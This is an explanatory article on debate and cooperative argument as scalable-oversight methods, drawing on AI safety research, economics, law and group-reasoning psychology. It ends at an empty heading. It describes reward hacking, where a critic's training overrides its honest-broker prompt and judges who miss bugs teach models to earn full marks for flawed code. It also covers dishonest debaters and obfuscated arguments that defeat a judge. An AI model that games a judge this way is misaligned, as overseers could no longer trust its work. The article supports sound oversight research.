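# Cooperative and Adversarial Argument as Ways to Correct Answers in AI Oversight

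## What are cooperative and adversarial argument, and why must AI oversight choose between them?

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can check the work of a more capable AI. The supervisor, which may be a person or a smaller AI model, must accept or reject an answer that it could not have produced. In one family of methods, one or more AIs argue about the answer in writing, and the supervisor uses their arguments to decide.

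In adversarial argument, instructions or rewards give each side the goal of beating the other. In cooperative argument, they give the participants the goal of reaching the right answer together. Anyone designing an oversight system around argument has to choose one or a mixture, because AIs need a prompt to argue and a reward to learn from arguing.

The need for such help grows as tasks become more complex. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Even an expert would struggle to judge its output directly. Asking the AI to explain itself is of limited help. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an AI's explanation can sound plausible without describing how the AI reached its answer, and that reading an argument is not enough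 to know whether to accept its claim.

### The main protocols

Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a program that merges two customer databases. The program is long, the engineer could not have written it, and it may contain a bug that deletes one of two customers who share a name.

The judge is the person or AI model that reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Here the judge is the engineer, who must decide whether the program works.

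In consultancy, one AI argues to the judge for one answer, with no opponent. For example, an AI told to defend the program explains to the engineer why it works. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for, so it first inspects the program, decides whether it works, and then argues for that conclusion.

In debate, two AIs argue opposing positions before a judge. One says the program is correct, the other says it deletes customers, and the engineer decides between them.

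In a proposer-and-critic protocol, one AI gives an answer and a second comments on it before the judge decides. One AI writes the program, another reads it and reports the missing customers, and the engineer judges the program.

Debate in this sense comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury, where the jurors know less than the witnesses but may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

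### Three choices behind two words

"Cooperative" and "adversarial" each refer to a combination of three design decisions that a designer can make separately, so they are not two ends of one scale.

An experimenter can assign an arguer's position, whatever the arguer believes, or let the arguer choose it. Irving and colleagues let the AIs choose, and even allowed both to give the same answer. Many later experiments assigned sides, which guarantees a disagreement but forces some AIs to defend answers they would reject. Assigning sides matters a good deal for consultancy because experimenters commonly give the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who simply trusts the consultant is then right half the time, however capable the consultant is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that this can make consultancy artificially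 weak, and so make debate look better by comparison. For that reason, they used open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, as their baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, also used open consultancy.

Another decision is what to reward the arguer for. A lawyer gains when the client wins, while a member of a repair crew gains when the machine works, no matter who diagnosed the problem correctly. An arguer can also gain from agreement itself, whether or not the agreed answer is true, and this incentive is easy to confuse with the crew's.

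The last decision is whether an outside judge or the arguers themselves give the verdict. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) separates debate before a judge from what researchers sometimes call multi-agent deliberation, in which several AI models exchange reasoning over multiple rounds to find a better answer. People often call both "multi-agent debate", which causes a lot of confusion when they compare results.

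| Setting | Where the position comes from | What the arguer gains from | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom (lawyers) | Assigned by the client's case | Winning | A judge or jury |
| Jury room | Chosen, and free to change | A right verdict | The jurors |
| Devil's advocate in a committee | Assigned | A good decision by the group | The group |
| Genuine dissenter in a committee | Chosen, from real belief | A good decision, as the dissenter sees it | The group |
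| AI debate | Often assigned; chosen in the 2018 proposal | Winning | A judge |
| Multi-agent discussion | Chosen, and free to change | A right answer, or agreement | The AIs, by consensus or vote |

These are typical cases, and real ones vary. A juror, for example, may mainly want to go home. The devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's view whatever their own opinion, is hard to classify because they have an assigned side, like a lawyer, but the same stake in the outcome as the rest of the group. A genuine dissenter differs from the devil's advocate in the first column and hardly at all in the others. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly clean test of whether it matters that the person objecting believes the objection.

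Arguers can also cooperate before an outside judge, as in the protocol of Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AIs begin with different answers of their own. At each turn they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and in either case the judge gives the final answer. In the debate condition that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, neither AI may switch. The two conditions therefore differ in both the arguers' stated goal and their freedom to change sides, so a difference in the judge's accuracy cannot by itself show which one caused it.

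Philosophers have a similar dispute about human argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes critics, many of them feminist philosophers, who object that combative argument lets aggressive people silence knowledgeable ones. Trudy Govier, a philosopher of argument, responded by distinguishing minimal adversariality, the opposition in any disagreement, from ancillary adversariality, the aggression that people add to it. John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill held that argument improves beliefs most when the people arguing truly disagree. On their view, arguers cooperate by opposing each other, because each finds the weak points in the other's position.

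Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?*, takes the middle position that arguments are adversarial or cooperative to different degrees, depending mainly on how far the parties' interests conflicted or converged before they began. AIs in training are unusual because their designer largely creates their interests by deciding what to reward, whereas people already have interests when they start to argue.

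### What an AI is told and what it is rewarded for

An instruction is something in the prompt, such as "be helpful to the judge", while an incentive is whatever the training process rewards. A protocol may instruct a model to cooperate but reward it for arguing adversarially.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between cooperative and adversarial argument in a proposer-and-critic experiment. One AI solved a mathematics problem and a second criticised the solution. A weaker AI judge then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If the share of votes in favour was r, the solver received r and the critic received 1 − r, so six favourable votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This reward is constant-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. One version of the critic's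 prompt, called "Honest Broker", instructed it to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only flaws that mattered. But a critic that obeyed would lose reward whenever it persuaded the judge that a correct solution was correct, and training on the reward overrode the prompt.

A good deal of the research on cooperative AI argument concerns instructions only. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, sort protocols by incentive and define each mathematically:

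- In competitive debate, a debater's utility is the probability that the judge adopts its position.
- In consensus-seeking debate, both debaters have the same utility, the probability that their answers match.
- In collaborative debate, a debater's utility is the mutual information between its message and the true answer, given the evidence and the messages so far. In plain terms, this is how much the message reduces uncertainty about the truth.

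The definitions are useful because they distinguish agreement from truth. But Chen and colleagues prompted models to behave in the corresponding ways rather than training them on these utilities. Jiang and colleagues likewise assume that their models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that both their protocol and debate would be vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model.

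That assumption may be reasonable for a model used without further training, but it may not hold for one that keeps learning from the judge's verdicts.

### Arguing over one answer, or training on many

Argument can help a person decide whether to accept a model's answer. The engineer, for example, reads a debate about the database program and then installs the program or sends it back. Zhang and colleagues study this use, in which the model is fixed and has already given its answer.

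The 2018 proposal had a different purpose, which OpenAI described as "a way to get a training signal". AIs would hold many debates, and training would use the verdicts to adjust the AIs so that they learned to give answers that survive criticism. After training, nobody would need to run the debate. Irving and colleagues note that the AI can stop after stating its answer. The engineer would receive a program from an AI that had learned to write programs under criticism, but would not see any argument about that program.

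A judge's mistake has different consequences in the two settings. If the engineer misses the bug at the moment of decision, one company loses some customer records. If a judge regularly misses that kind of bug during training, the AI can learn that programs with such bugs get full marks. Learning to score well with the judge without doing the task better is called reward hacking. Elasky and colleagues add that approving a wrong answer is worse in training than rejecting a right one, because approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward.

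A protocol could therefore work well for a reader with one decision to make and badly as a source of rewards, or the reverse, so evidence about one use is at best suggestive about the other.

### Why known answers are the test

The tasks that most need oversight have no answer key, so nobody can tell whether an argument led the judge to the truth. Researchers get around this by using questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason. They kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results, since anyone who had such answers in practice would train on them directly and skip the judge.

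Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the most natural measure, but it can overrate a judge who doesn't check the answers. If 80 out of 100 programs are correct, a judge who approves everything scores 80% and misses every bug. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. Chen and colleagues prefer F2, which gives extra weight to finding all the errors.

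These measures all leave some things out. A solution can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, and the score will not show it. Questions about values, or about which of two research plans is more promising, may have no agreed answer to score against. Kenton and colleagues warn that on such questions a judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell persuasive nonsense from sound reasoning. People also argue for reasons other than finding the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theorists treat consensus as the goal of argument, because groups have to coordinate. A committee, for example, might sensibly accept a slightly worse decision that everyone will carry out.

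### The 2019 call for experiments on people

Whether debate works depends partly on the judge, who is human in the original proposal. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that this makes debate a question for psychology as much as for computer science. AI systems of the time could not hold a real debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which two people would debate in place of the AIs and a third would judge. The question for each experiment was "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?"

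The word "winning" matters, since in an experiment with randomly picked debaters, honesty might win only because the liars had not practised. Irving and Askell wanted debaters to train against each other first, with the better ones kept on. Even then, they expected to be unsure whether a better way of lying remained undiscovered.

Irving and Askell also described what a good task would look like. The experimenters must know the true answer, but false answers must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and a complete proof must be too long to fit into the debate. The judge needs at least some facts to check. A liar's voice or timing should not reveal the lie, because an AI might show no such signs. There must also be enough questions and people for reliable statistics. Ideally, the task would resemble real work and probe known human biases. They admitted that these demands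 conflict, and suggested starting with artificial tasks.

Their own informal trials show how easily such an experiment can go wrong. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the one pixel that each debater could reveal. The honest player usually won, but a judge could spoil the game by demanding many details quickly, since people are slow to invent consistent lies. In a debate between experts on a problem in theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. Two debates are not proof, but they suggest that small details of structure can decide the result.

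Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out how well untrained people judge debates, whether anyone can identify the good judges, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether training improves their judging. They also asked which kinds of question people answer more reliably and which restrictions on debaters would make judging easier. They would accept comparative results, since they thought a finding that one debate structure reliably beats another was more likely to hold for future AI than a finding with 90% confidence that some structure leads to the truth.

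Their last question was whether several judges would do better if one is not good enough, and whether the judges should simply vote or discuss the answer first.

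## Why would opposition, or cooperation, lead a judge to the truth?

A debate can help a judge only if it is easier to win with the truth than without it. Irving and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Each AI can expose a false step in the other's argument. The dispute narrows as it goes on, until it reaches a claim the judge can check. The third reason, which they called their central claim, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They thought only experiments could show where this claim holds.

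### The holiday debate

In their example, a person asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The person can compare two destinations but cannot survey every place on earth. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

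The person in this story may change their mind twice, from Bali to Alaska when Alice mentions passports, and back to Bali when Bob mentions the expedited service. Because a judge can feel sure and still be missing something, the debate continues until one AI has nothing left to say that it thinks would change the judge's mind.

Alice and Bob also leave out almost everything they could say about beaches, prices and the weather in February. Each statement answers the one before it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an opening move is good but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game. A single line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they did not follow, because either of them would have chosen a better line if one existed. The rules are therefore strict, and if Alice answers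 the point about Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she loses even if Hawaii is the best choice. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they were interested in how AIs would argue at the end of training, when each already knows its best case.

Lying may be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one contradiction. This is plausible when the facts are closely connected, as the parts of a photograph are, but less so for an isolated fact. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence are also a problem, since refuting one piece should not settle the matter. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters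 state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

The judge's false beliefs or gaps in knowledge can also prevent a correct verdict. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both AIs accept but the judge does not. Even the last, simplest step of the argument may involve concepts the judge doesn't know, as in a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long.

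### How far a weak judge could reach

Irving and colleagues made the idea of narrowing precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can settle the questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find, like a completed sudoku. If two AIs debate perfectly before it, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, though possibly only after a very long time.

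One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says 170. She must also give a figure for each half of the range. The true figures are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so if hers add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob points out a half that is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds she is making a claim about a single number. The judge checks the addition in each round and then tests whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below a billion takes about thirty.

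The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy because they do not expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE. The proof depends most heavily on Bob always being able to tell which half is wrong.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob may know that Alice's argument contains a mistake and still be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is so hard that RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on that difficulty.

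Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. In the original protocol he has to pick one range to challenge, so he has a one in ten chance of picking the right one. Alice then divides that range into ten more, and Bob has to pick again. After three rounds, the chance that he has picked the right range every time is one in a thousand. Lying took Alice very little effort and refuting her is almost impossible, which is the reverse of the central claim.

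*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an earlier reply by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes protocols in which the AI arguing for the correct answer can win with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. For a large computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would remove the main attraction of debate.

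In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true, rather than find the false part. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off Bob was and on whether she got the direction right. They continue with the part she picked, and in the last round human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

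In the factoring example, Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Every range then has a 90% chance of containing no factor, which fits his view that the number is not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks most likely contains no factor, and Bob's 90% is off by only ten percentage points. If she tries the same trick in the next round, he is off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing from her false claim.

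Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general, with computation comparable to Alice's. But Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument, so an honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion survives small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ times ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. If 40 of 60 studies are favourable, ten of those would have to fail before the majority disappeared. When ten fail at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of failing and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten necessary steps is less stable. If one step picked at random is wrong, each step has a one in ten chance of being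 wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

The protocol therefore suits overlapping evidence, as in medicine or law, better than long chains of deduction. It rejects a true claim if the prover cannot find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer kind of error.

The guarantee also weakens quickly with more levels of splitting or more parts in each split. An honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, so with ρ at 4 and three levels it may be as small as 1/256. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, which is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten. The main theorem also needed correction because an early version defined stability wrongly. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

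### Rivals with evidence that nobody can forge

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, usually with lawyers, lobbyists or sellers in place of AIs. Whether the judge reaches the truth depends largely on whether the parties can lie or can only withhold information.

Suppose a supplier sells an engineer a program that has been through ten tests, and every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The supplier has a signed report of the score, which it can show or withhold but not forge, and it gains when the engineer rates the program more highly. If the engineer reasons strategically, she can learn the score without hearing from a rival. If she took silence to mean an average score of 5, suppliers with 6 or more would show their reports. She would then take silence to mean a score between 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so suppliers with 3, 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The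 same reasoning repeats until silence can only mean 0.

Now suppose the engineer is naive and takes silence to mean 5. A supplier with a score of 3 can keep quiet, and the engineer will believe the score is 5. But suppose a rival holds the same report and gains when the engineer thinks worse of the program. The rival will show any score below 5 and the supplier will show any score above it, so even a naive engineer learns the truth.

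*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) concludes that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough if the decision maker is neither. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less knowledge and sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full revelation is that somebody must want the facts known, whatever they are.

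The one experiment on AI systems in the 2018 debate proposal fits this model. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six chosen by the two players, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. Random pixels are a weak baseline, though, and the experiment did not test how well one honest helper would have done by choosing all six.

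Opposed rivals can also make matters worse, even when nobody can lie. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who each hold different evidence, or none, and pay a cost to present it. A party with moderately good evidence expects the other side's evidence to move the decision maker, on average, towards what the party believes. It therefore has less to lose by staying silent than it would if it were alone, so it presents less. The decision maker hears from a second party but learns less from the first, and in some cases ends up worse off. When parties instead pay for hiding evidence, as when a regulator fines a carmaker for unreported accidents, each additional party makes the others disclose more. Kartik and colleagues conclude that their results qualify the usual arguments for adversarial procedure in court.

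### Rivals who can say anything

Economists call statements cheap talk when speakers give up nothing to make them and nobody can verify them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982, with one adviser speaking to one decision maker. How much the adviser can convey depends on how closely their interests match. The model always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the talk carries no information, the listener ignores it, and neither of them gains by changing strategy alone.

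A judge is less likely to learn the truth from two rivals who care only about the verdict. Suppose a program is equally likely to work or to be faulty, and two AIs both know which. One gains if the engineer installs it, and the other gains if the engineer doesn't. The engineer can't test anything, so must decide based only on what the AIs say.

Suppose the engineer's way of listening leads to installing 80% of working programs and only 30% of faulty ones. The defender of a faulty program could then argue exactly as it would for a working one. No reply from the critic could push the installation rate below 80%, because the critic would already be using that reply against working programs. The defender can therefore get a faulty program installed at least 80% of the time, so the 30% rate cannot last. In any equilibrium, the engineer installs working and faulty programs equally often and is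 wrong half the time, the same as if there had been no arguments.

This argument fails once the engineer can check a claim. If the engineer can run the function and look, saying "The function deletes the second customer called Smith" helps the speaker only when the program is faulty. This is why the narrowing in the holiday debate matters. The AIs' early statements are cheap talk, but each commits its speaker to a later claim that the judge can test. Even when the judge can't test a claim, lying may still harm the liar. Vaccari (2023) studies two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests, and notes that a decision maker can rely on them when misreporting would harm them too much to be worthwhile. Rival advisers can also help in some cheap-talk models, but in those models the advisers' preferences depend on the facts as well as on the decision.

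### Courts that argue and courts that investigate

Legal systems choose between adversarial procedure, in which the parties bring the evidence, and inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge or another official investigates. Formal models differ on which is better. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds that neither is always better. In its model, the parties know more than a neutral investigator, but the court sees only the most favourable evidence from each side, whereas the investigator reports the average.

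*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2000) compared the two procedures in the laboratory. Which did better depended on who held which information. A possible reason is that if only one party knows a damaging document exists, the opponent doesn't know to ask for it, and a neutral official who questions everyone may do better. If the opponent suspects what is missing, it has a strong reason to keep pressing.

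In AI debate, the debaters' knowledge of each other's weak points matters as much as their motives. Two copies of the same model probably have much the same knowledge, which should help each anticipate the other's lies. It also means they share blind spots, so neither will expose a mistake that both make.

### The formal case for cooperation

Chen and colleagues argue that it would be better to change what the arguers want. Their model has a question with two possible answers, such as whether a program has a bug, and an ideal judge who weighs evidence correctly. Before any debate, the judge has the two AIs' initial answers and reasons, written X₀. The judge's belief is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a bug. Each message m adds to it:

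log [ P(m, if there is a bug) / P(m, if there is no bug) ]

with both probabilities taken given X₀. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. The first AI sends a message that is four times as likely if there is a bug, and the second sends one that is eight times as likely if there is none. The odds become 4 to 8, so the probability of a bug is one third. If an AI would send the same message either way, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the judge learns nothing. Adding up the messages in this way assumes that they are separate pieces of evidence, which is doubtful in a debate, where each message answers the last.

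According to Proposition 2.2 in the first version of the paper, the judge's error rate is the same with competitive debate as with no debate. According to Proposition 2.3, collaborative debate never raises the error rate, and lowers it whenever the messages carry new information about the answer. A later version renumbers these as Propositions 2.4 and 2.8.

The easy half of the proof is that an ideal judge can ignore what the AIs say, so neither kind of debate can push the error rate above R₀. The other half has to show that competitive debate never pushes it below R₀. In the first version, this rests on the bare assertion that two very capable debaters, each making the best possible case, will produce messages unrelated to the truth. The later version has a better argument, that competitive debate always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the judge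 ignores them.

The two error rates, however, are not defined in the same way:

- Competitive: min over judges, **max** over equilibria, of P(judge is wrong)
- Collaborative: min over judges, **min** over equilibria, of P(judge is wrong)

Competitive debate is scored by its worst equilibrium for the judge, and collaborative debate by its best. If the judge can ignore the transcript, this scoring guarantees that collaborative debate does at least as well as competitive debate, whatever the arguers are like. A fair comparison would score both by the same rule.

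If we compare cooperation and competition at their best equilibria, the result depends on whether the judge can check claims. With pure cheap talk between two AIs that know the same facts, the argument about the faulty program applies to every equilibrium, so competition stays at R₀ and cooperation keeps its advantage. If the judge can check claims, competition may also do better than R₀, and we can no longer tell from the propositions which structure is better. Chen and colleagues accept part of this, describing the competitive result as a worst case that is compatible with experiments in which debate helped the judge.

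If we compare cooperation and opposition at their worst equilibria, cooperation loses its advantage. The collaborative reward is the mutual information between message and answer, which does not depend on which words the AI uses. An AI that says "bug" exactly when there is no bug gets the same reward as one that tells the truth. A judge who must decide how to interpret the messages before knowing which code the AIs use can do no better than ignore them. This problem seems far-fetched in practice because AIs write in ordinary English, but cooperation then relies partly on their using English honestly, which the reward does not require.

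The condition for a strict improvement is also slightly too weak, because new information reduces errors only if it sometimes changes the verdict. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that there is no bug, and a message will move that confidence to either 95% or 70%. The message is informative, but the judge gives the same verdict either way and is wrong as often as before.

A modest argument for cooperation still has some force. An arguer who gains by informing the judge has no reason to say uninformative things, but one who gains only by winning may. Chen and colleagues also found that models told to collaborate did better at helping a judge detect errors, though these models were only instructed to collaborate, not rewarded for informing the judge.

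### One AI and a fallible checker

A judge may need neither an opponent nor a friendly arguer. Zhang and colleagues analyse a person who questions a single AI about a single claim. The person asks for details, checks them, and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. The person accepts the claim after enough checks pass, but rejects it if time runs out first. Zhang and colleagues bound the risk of accepting a false claim without assuming anything about the AI's honesty.

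The checks need a known chance of catching a false claim, however cleverly the AI answers. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organiser checks whichever speakers the AI suggests, the AI can steer the organiser away from the clash. But if the organiser checks one of the schedule's 50 requirements at random, a flawed schedule has at least a 1 in 50 chance of failing, whatever the AI writes. Questions that only ask for clarification are allowed, but they don't count as evidence.

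More checking is not always better, because people make mistakes when they check and an honest AI sometimes gives a poor answer. Suppose each check passes a false claim at most half the time, even allowing for human error, and passes a true claim 95% of the time. If a claim must pass five checks, the person accepts a false one at most about 3% of the time and a true one about 77% of the time. With ten checks, those figures fall to about 0.1% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues work out which numbers of checks meet set targets for both rates, and show that several small checks can succeed where one large check with the same total effort would be too demanding. Their guarantee depends on the accuracy of the catch rate that somebody supplies for each task, which is feasible to calculate for a schedule or a piece of arithmetic, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a research plan.

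### What each structure assumes

Opposition depends on a judge who can check claims. The judge may need to check only one, as in the prime-counting debate, but the arguers must be able to narrow the dispute to a claim the judge can check. Prover-estimator debate reduces what the honest side has to find, but a human still judges the last claim. If the judge can't check any claims, a debate between two perfectly matched opponents gives the judge no information.

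Cooperation assumes that the AIs share the judge's goal. A designer would have to give them that goal through the reward. The reward in Chen and colleagues' model depends on how much a message reveals about the true answer, which the designer can't measure without an answer key. A designer who lacks one can reward the AIs for agreeing with each other or for winning the judge's approval, but rewarding approval encourages reward hacking.

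## Do people reason better in groups, and does it matter whether they argue to win?

Argument can help a judge only if people can recognise a good argument. Psychologists have tested this by giving people a puzzle with a known answer, first alone and then in a group. Most of their experiments study deliberation, in which the people who discuss the puzzle also answer it. Each participant therefore both argues and judges, unlike the engineer who only reads what two AIs write about a program.

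### Four cards and a rule

The best-known puzzle is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

The correct choice is A and 7, but most people get this wrong, usually by choosing A and 4. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule also allows consonants to have even numbers. There are 16 possible selections, so someone choosing at random would be right about 6% of the time.

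David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of people solved the task alone and 70% solved it in small groups. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite two later experiments with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, asked people to estimate how individuals and groups would do on the task, and most of them, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion would help.

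Groups could do better simply because one member knows the answer and convinces the others. Suppose one person in ten can solve the task alone, and people join groups of five at random. About 41% of the groups will then contain at least one solver. If solvers always convinced the others and no other group found the answer, about 41% of groups would succeed. A success rate of 70% suggests that some groups without a solver worked out the answer while they talked.

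*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) is a much larger collection of group discussions. It contains 500 online text chats about the selection task, each among two to five people, most of them paid crowd workers. Each person answered alone, chatted with the group for about five minutes, and then answered again. Each earned a bonus for a right answer, regardless of how the others answered. The share of people with the fully correct answer rose from 11% before the discussion to 33% after it.

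In 43.8% of the groups where at least one member finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it, so discussion can produce a right answer as well as spread one. Among all groups that started without the answer, the share that found it was probably lower, since two thirds of all participants still finished with a wrong answer. The groups that started without the answer and found it spent a larger share of their messages on reasoning (43.8%, against 37.8% in groups where somebody already had it) and a smaller share on proposing solutions.

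### When the truth wins

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called it "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer as soon as one member has it, even if everyone else disagrees. The pattern holds for what he called intellective tasks, whose answers people can prove using words or mathematics they already share. Laughlin and Alan Ellis added in 1986 that the member with the right answer needs enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

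The member who is right might also win just by sounding sure. There is some evidence for this. In an earlier experiment with easy mathematics problems, the more confident member of a pair was wrong in 12 cases, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, set out to separate the two explanations. They mainly used a different puzzle from Wason's:

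Paul, who is married, has his eyes on Linda. Linda has hers on Patrick, who is unmarried. Is anyone married looking at anyone unmarried?

Most people answer that nobody can tell, because the puzzle leaves out whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes, because there is such a pair either way. If Linda is married, the pair is Linda and Patrick. If not, it is Paul and Linda.

Trouche and colleagues first tested arguments without a speaker. People answered the puzzle online, rated their confidence, and then read one short written argument against their answer. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and nearly all of them could explain why. None of the 19 people who had answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. Confidence made no clear difference. Among those who had given the usual wrong answer, 42% of the more confident half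 changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half.

The winning argument might still have persuaded people because of its wording. To test this, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the correct answer. They showed people the same argument for "yes", and only one of 26 accepted it.

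In another version, everyone read an argument for each answer, which is the closest of these experiments to a judge reading a debate. Of the 50 people who had started with the usual wrong answer, 21 switched to the right one, while the other 29 stayed wrong even after reading a correct two-sentence proof. None of the five who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

Conversation worked better than reading. In a classroom experiment with groups of three to five, 22% of students solved the puzzle alone and 63% solved it after discussion. All 11 groups that contained a solver adopted the right answer, though Trouche and colleagues left out one group that rejected its solver's answer on the defensible ground that a widower may be neither married nor unmarried. In five of the 11, a single solver had faced a group that agreed on the wrong answer. In four, a member with the right answer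 was not the most confident person in the group. Three more groups found the right answer although nobody had started with it. Conversation may have worked better because students could say what they didn't follow and hear the argument again in other words. In Irving and Askell's informal trials, judges also did better once they could ask questions.

Later, 39% of the students solved two new puzzles of the same type on their own, which shows that some had also understood the argument rather than just given in to it.

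### When it doesn't

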